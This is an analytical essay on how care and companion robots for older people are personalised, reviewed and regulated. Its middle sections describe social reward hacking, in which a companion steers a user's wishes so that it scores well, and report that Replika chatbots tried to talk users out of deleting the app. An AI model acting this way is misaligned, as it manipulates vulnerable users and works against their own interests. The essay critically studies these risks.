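Cruz-Sandoval, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *PODER*, asked seven retired people aged 62 to 91 to program a robot called CARMEN. Six had mild cognitive impairment, and the seventh had just been diagnosed with dementia. Only one had worked with software before. Each spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours with a researcher, deciding how the robot should respond when a user does well at a memory game, when a week of exercises hasn't helped as she expected, and when she has had a stressful day. They could write the robot's lines on large paper cut-outs, draw its facial expressions and stick them on, or move its head by hand to show it how to nod. The participant and researcher then built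 the program together from blocks on a screen and watched the robot perform it.

The participants had thought of themselves only as users of technology, but after the session they began to see themselves as programmers and wanted to take part in the whole process of making a robot. They rated the tools 68 out of 100 for usability, which is about average. The study is good evidence that people with mild cognitive impairment can say in some detail how a robot should treat them, but much weaker evidence that they could change a robot at home, because a researcher sat beside them throughout and nobody had to use the result in daily life.

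Clinicians and families can change robots too. Kubota, Peterson and colleagues (2020) had neuropsychologists try a system for programming treatments on a small robot. The neuropsychologists found it easy to learn, but asked for a way to change the robot's role once it was in use. *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which relatives and carers of people with dementia add life stories and photographs through a website, and the robot's language models use them in conversations about the past. In the first trial the robot replied slowly and took turns clumsily, so the researchers redesigned the system. They report replies in under six seconds and consistently positive feedback, but these results are more about the quality of the conversations than about whether the robot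 improved anyone's life.

Relatives who supply the memories also decide what the robot will talk about. A daughter might upload forty photographs of her parents' wedding and none of her mother's first husband. Her mother may be glad he was left out or may miss him, and someone should ask her while she is still able to answer.

Changing what a robot does with its hands is harder. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study, with no results yet, in which nurses, therapists, relatives and friends who look after older people will teach a pair of robot arms by guiding them through household tasks. Participants will visit a research house up to three times and choose their own tasks on the last visit. An augmented-reality display will show them what the arms have learned before the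 arms move. The researchers will also measure how well people predict the robot's performance. This is worth measuring because wrongly thinking an arm has learned to pass a hot drink safely is worse than knowing it hasn't.

For care homes, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends controls that let carers change a robot's content quickly, without waiting for technical staff. A carer could also use them to overrule a resident, so the robot should at least show the resident what has changed and who changed it.

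### What a refusal can tell the software

Inferring what users want from their behaviour requires no effort from them, but behaviour often has several explanations. In this invented example, Joan's robot reminds her about her walk on three afternoons, and she says no each time. Suppose she turns down any one reminder with probability 0.3 if she wants reminders in general, and 0.9 if she doesn't. The software starts by treating these two possibilities as equally likely.

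The chance of three refusals is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 if she wants reminders and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 27 times as large, if she doesn't. The chance that she wants reminders falls to 1/4 after the first refusal, 1/10 after the second and 1/28 after the third. The software would then calculate a probability of about 96% that she doesn't want them, and stopping the reminders would seem reasonable.

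But Joan might generally want reminders and be in a low mood this week. Suppose she would also refuse 90% of the time in that case, and the software initially treats all three explanations as equally likely.

| Explanation | Chance at the start | Chance of three refusals | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants reminders and feels as usual | 1/3 | 0.027 | about 2% |
| She doesn't want reminders | 1/3 | 0.729 | about 49% |
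| She wants reminders but is in low mood | 1/3 | 0.729 | about 49% |

The chance that Joan wants reminders is now about 51%, counting both explanations in which she does. Only the list of explanations has changed, not her behaviour. More refusals would leave the last two explanations equally likely, because both predict refusals equally well. If Joan doesn't want reminders, the robot should stop, but if she is in low mood, it would be better for someone to visit her. To find out which is true, someone has to ask her.

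The calculation also treats each refusal as separate evidence. If Joan had a cold all week, the three refusals had one cause and should count for less.

Missed sessions in a real study are just as hard to interpret. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) put a robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy. The participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, which the researchers say is better than usual for sessions led by family carers. Relatives often helped to start them. A participant who missed a session may have been bored, may have forgotten about it, or may have had no relative at home to help. Software that recorded every missed session as a refusal would partly be learning when relatives were available.

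A wrong inference can also go uncorrected because the robot acts on it. If Joan's robot concludes that she doesn't like walks and stops mentioning them, she has fewer chances to accept one. The software keeps correctly predicting that she'll stay in, so it scores well on its own measure. Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots sometimes try something different or ask whether an old conclusion still holds. They add that robots should introduce changes gradually for people who find surprises distressing, such as some autistic children.

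### Talking it over

Clinicians often set goals with their patients and change them as treatment goes on, which can make patients more likely to keep to it. But clinicians have little time to revise the goals of a robot in someone's home, so Kubota, Pei and colleagues (2023) explore in *Get SMART* how the robot itself could support discussions about goals.

Joan's robot could ask, "Would you like me to stop reminding you?" This is better than guessing, but her answer may not separate the two likely explanations, that she doesn't want reminders or that she is low and wants to be left in peace. Suppose she would say yes 90% of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a yes would shift the odds to only about 53% to 47% in favor of the first. It would be more useful to ask something she'd probably answer differently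 in the two cases, such as how she has been sleeping or whether she has spoken to her friend this week.

The question can also influence her answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference when asked for it. In a well-known experiment, people were more willing to choose a medical treatment when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong view beforehand. If Joan mildly favours reminders but agrees to stop them, she may come to dislike them because she turned them down.

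Asking her can still be useful. One day the robot could ask whether she wants to *keep* the reminders, and another day whether she wants to *stop* them. If she says yes to both, she probably hasn't made up her mind, and the robot should choose whichever option is easier to reverse.

### A companion that changes what its user wants

So far, the difficulty has been finding out what Joan wants. But a companion that talks to her every day may also change what she wants.

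Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that alignment research has usually treated people's goals as stable and formed independently of their interactions with the system. But a companion can affect both the goals it learns from and the user's judgement of how well it serves those goals. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

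They are particularly worried about what they call social reward hacking, in which a system uses social and emotional cues to get a high score while harming the person's long-term well-being. Suppose Joan has ten wishes for her week and her robot can help with four of them. Its score is the share of her wishes that it fulfils, so it gets 40%. An engineer could raise the score by making the robot able to help with a fifth wish. But the score would rise to 100% if Joan stopped wanting the other six things, such as a trip to the coast with her friend. Software that learns by trial and error might learn that she mentions the coast less if it changes the subject to something she enjoys. Nobody would have intended this, and Joan might report that she was very satisfied. The robot would have helped to create the kind of adaptive preference that worried Sen.

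Kirk and colleagues write mainly about chatbots, and it isn't certain that a body makes the problem worse. Andriella and colleagues cite a review of 65 studies in which people generally thought better of physically present robots than of virtual ones, but other studies found no difference in trust. A robot can also act on its user's surroundings, for example by bringing her a blanket and the remote control whenever she sits down.

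They also mention a care home resident who refused to sleep without PARO. This isn't necessarily dependence, since plenty of people can't sleep without the radio on. It would matter more whether the resident had slept well before PARO arrived, and what would happen if its battery failed one night.

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and general values. Joan may want to stay in her chair this afternoon, hope to keep her hip moving, think of herself as a walker, and value her independence. Software that learns from her daily choices will mostly detect her momentary wants. If it then makes staying in her chair more and more pleasant, she may eventually stop thinking of herself as a walker.

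One proposal is to judge an AI system by how it influences a person's preferences over time. Among other things, the changes should be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. These standards are reasonable, but coherence should be interpreted loosely. For example, a man who swore he would never use a wheelchair and now loves his is better off, even though his preferences have reversed.

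In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems in general to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They say flourishing should be "user-authored" and warn that the project could otherwise become paternalistic. They contrast consented guidance, where people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, with technocratic imposition, where someone else sets or enforces those goals. On their view, Joan could choose a robot that encourages her to walk, and her neighbour could choose one that only follows instructions.

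This is a good answer to the question of who should decide, but it assumes that the user's wishes are her own. After a year with a persuasive companion, Joan's idea of a good life may come partly from the robot's manufacturer. That can't disqualify her from deciding, because everyone's ideas come partly from friends, parents and newspapers. But her consent to the robot's influence counts for less if that influence produced it.

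### Influence she would endorse

Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them, mainly for the benefit of the system or its designer rather than for the person's own considered interests. They say influence can be acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent, and leaves the user free to refuse.

All three conditions are necessary. Suppose Joan really does want to walk more, and consider three ways a robot could get her out of her chair:

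- It says that the rain has stopped and reminds her that she told it she sleeps better after a walk.
- It says that it will be sad if she stays in.
- It plays music she finds dull from three o'clock, so that she gets bored of sitting.

All three might serve Joan's goal, but the second is false, and the third works only because she doesn't know about it. A designer can test for this by asking whether the method would still work if the robot explained it. Joan could hear exactly why the robot mentioned her sleep and still find it a good reason to go out. The dull music would fail the test, because she would change the station if she learned why it was dull.

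Some bad methods, such as nagging, pass that test because they work even on people who know what is being done to them. So the freedom to refuse matters too, and refusing has to be easy. If Joan has to work through four menus or listen to a speech about her hip to stop the reminders, she isn't very free to refuse them.

Joan could also give permission in advance. On a good day, she might tell the robot to try once more if she refuses because she is feeling low. This is close to what Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance. The permission should be easy to cancel and should run out after a few months, or the robot could keep acting on it long after she has changed her mind.

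It would be better for a person, not the robot, to ask the user about the robot's influence on her, both before it begins and again later. Asking only afterwards whether she is happy with it isn't enough, because someone who has become very attached to a companion will probably say yes.

If Joan's answers differ, neither should automatically take priority. Suppose she used to prefer ringing her friend in the evening and now prefers talking to the robot. She may now find her friend dull, or the robot may have stopped offering to place the call. A record of what the robot offered would help show which happened. If the robot stopped offering, it should start again before anyone concludes that she has changed.

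### What the company can change

Joan and her niece can agree on everything and still not control the robot, because its manufacturer usually controls the software.

Manufacturers may have a financial reason to encourage attachment. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) discuss the growing use of phone apps designed to provide friendship, romance and a kind of therapy. Kirk and colleagues report that chatbots made by Replika, one of the companies behind these apps, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. They also quote its chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises them. A robot company that charges by the month faces a similar temptation because a customer who joins a choir and no longer needs a companion may cancel.

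Selling the robot for a single payment would weaken that temptation, but the company would then have to keep paying for servers and repairs for customers who no longer pay it.

In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. It made Moxie, a talking robot for young children that cost about $800. Moxie depended on remote servers for its conversations, so parents had to explain to their children that it would soon stop talking. The company later released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a home computer. This was much better than nothing, but many people who use companion robots couldn't set it up.

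A company can also change a companion without shutting it down. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of heartbreak among AI companion users after the rules on sexual content changed, and of grief when services shut down. A remote update could likewise change a robot's manner overnight, or the activities it encourages. Some updates must be installed immediately, such as one that stops strangers from accessing the camera. But if an update changes what the robot encourages Joan to do, it revises her goals, and the company should have to get her agreement first.

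The best time to plan for a closure is before the sale, when buyers could insist on several months' notice, a copy of their settings that another robot can use, and basic functions that work without the company's servers. Andriella and colleagues add that someone who has come to rely on a robot may need help to regain her independence when the robot is gone. If it reminds her to take her tablets, she should have a pill box and a chart on the fridge, and some practice using them, before the reminders stop.

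"Social Robots and Human Flourishing" also warns against using what a robot has learned about one person with the next. If a care home gives a dead resident's robot to someone new without resetting it, the robot may keep the volume high and avoid talking about the war because that suited the previous resident.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the company doesn't intend this.

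The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. This can include robots, since the definition doesn't exclude machines with bodies. A robot that learned which wording Joan finds hardest to refuse would meet the definition, but one that only followed a programmer's rule to suggest a walk at eleven probably wouldn't.

The threshold of significant harm limits the ban. The ban might well apply to a robot that persuaded a confused man to spend his savings on upgrades, but is much less likely to apply to one that keeps Joan talking for an extra half hour every evening. The Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could argue that a year of such evenings had isolated her, but would have to show that the robot was responsible.

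Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies to robots that handle personal data. Among other things, it requires companies to collect only the data they need and to use it only for stated purposes. Andriella and colleagues point out that people may agree to a microphone without realising what a company can infer from the recordings. Joan may know that her robot hears her say no to a walk, but not that its software has estimated a 49% chance that she is in low mood. Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots tell users what they have inferred as well as what they have recorded, so that users can dispute it.

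China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 that covered products and services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally through text, images, sound or video. This wording would cover a talking companion such as ElliQ, whether or not it has a body, but probably not PARO, which imitates a seal. Under the draft, providers could not make replacing social contact a design goal or imitate an older user's relatives. The rule on design goals goes further than the European ban, because a regulator could object to a product's aim without first proving serious harm.

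Neither of the European laws requires anyone to ask Joan after six months whether she still wants to be reminded about her walk, so the people around her would have to arrange that.

### A review procedure

Andriella and colleagues work through the example of a robot that gives memory and thinking exercises to older people with mild cognitive impairment. It adapts only the difficulty of the exercises, the frequency of reminders and the style of encouragement. Users can choose other exercises or turn the adaptation off, and therapists regularly check what the software has concluded about them. Developers, clinicians and carers each have stated responsibilities. All of this would be useful to Joan, but the example doesn't include a date for asking whether she wants to do the exercises at all. (The researchers list the question of how to reassess the need for personalisation over time among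 those still open.)

An agreement for Joan's robot could begin by separating what different people may change.

| Who may make the change | What they may change |
|---|---|
| Nobody in the household, and no update | the robot never locks her in, claims to be human or hides that it is recording, and she can always switch it off |
| Joan alone | whether it mentions walks, how often, its voice, what it talks about |
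| Joan together with the person affected | medication reminders, with her doctor; when it rings for help after a fall, with her niece |
| The software | the time and wording of reminders, within limits Joan has set, with a list of changes she can read and undo |
| The manufacturer | urgent security repairs; anything that alters the robot's goals waits for Joan's agreement |

The first row contains hard limits. It should stay short, because Joan can't decide anything in it for herself. Disputes between her and her niece about the third row need the kind of negotiation described for Louis and his family.

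Joan and someone she trusts could then review the goals after the first month and every three months after that. Three months is a guess, and a person whose health is changing quickly may need reviews more often. They should also meet after a bereavement, a stay in hospital, a new diagnosis, or a run of refusals that the software can't explain. The person she trusts shouldn't work for the manufacturer or be paying for the robot. Joan's niece helped set it up and may be attached to the idea, so Joan should have part of the conversation without her, and with the robot switched off.

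It would help to talk about Joan's life first and then the robot. Her friend might ask what she did last week that she'd like to do again, and what she has stopped doing. They could then go through the list of changes the software has made and ask whether Joan would have made each one herself. Finally, she can keep, change, or drop each goal, or send the robot back.

Suppose her three refusals lead to such a meeting. Her friend asks about the walks, and Joan says that the neighbour who used to come with her has moved away and she doesn't like going alone. This wasn't among the software's three explanations, so it couldn't have found the answer however many times she refused. The robot could help her find somebody to walk with instead of changing how often it reminds her, and she and her friend could see in a month whether that has worked.

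Ruth, who has advanced dementia, can't take part in a conversation like this, so the people who know her best would have to watch how she responds to the robot, try small changes one at a time, and write down what happened. They also need a rule for what happens to a goal if nobody reviews it. Goals like daily exercise or singing should lapse unless someone renews them. Otherwise, a robot could keep prompting her for years to do something she has come to hate. A fall alarm should stay on until someone decides to turn it off.
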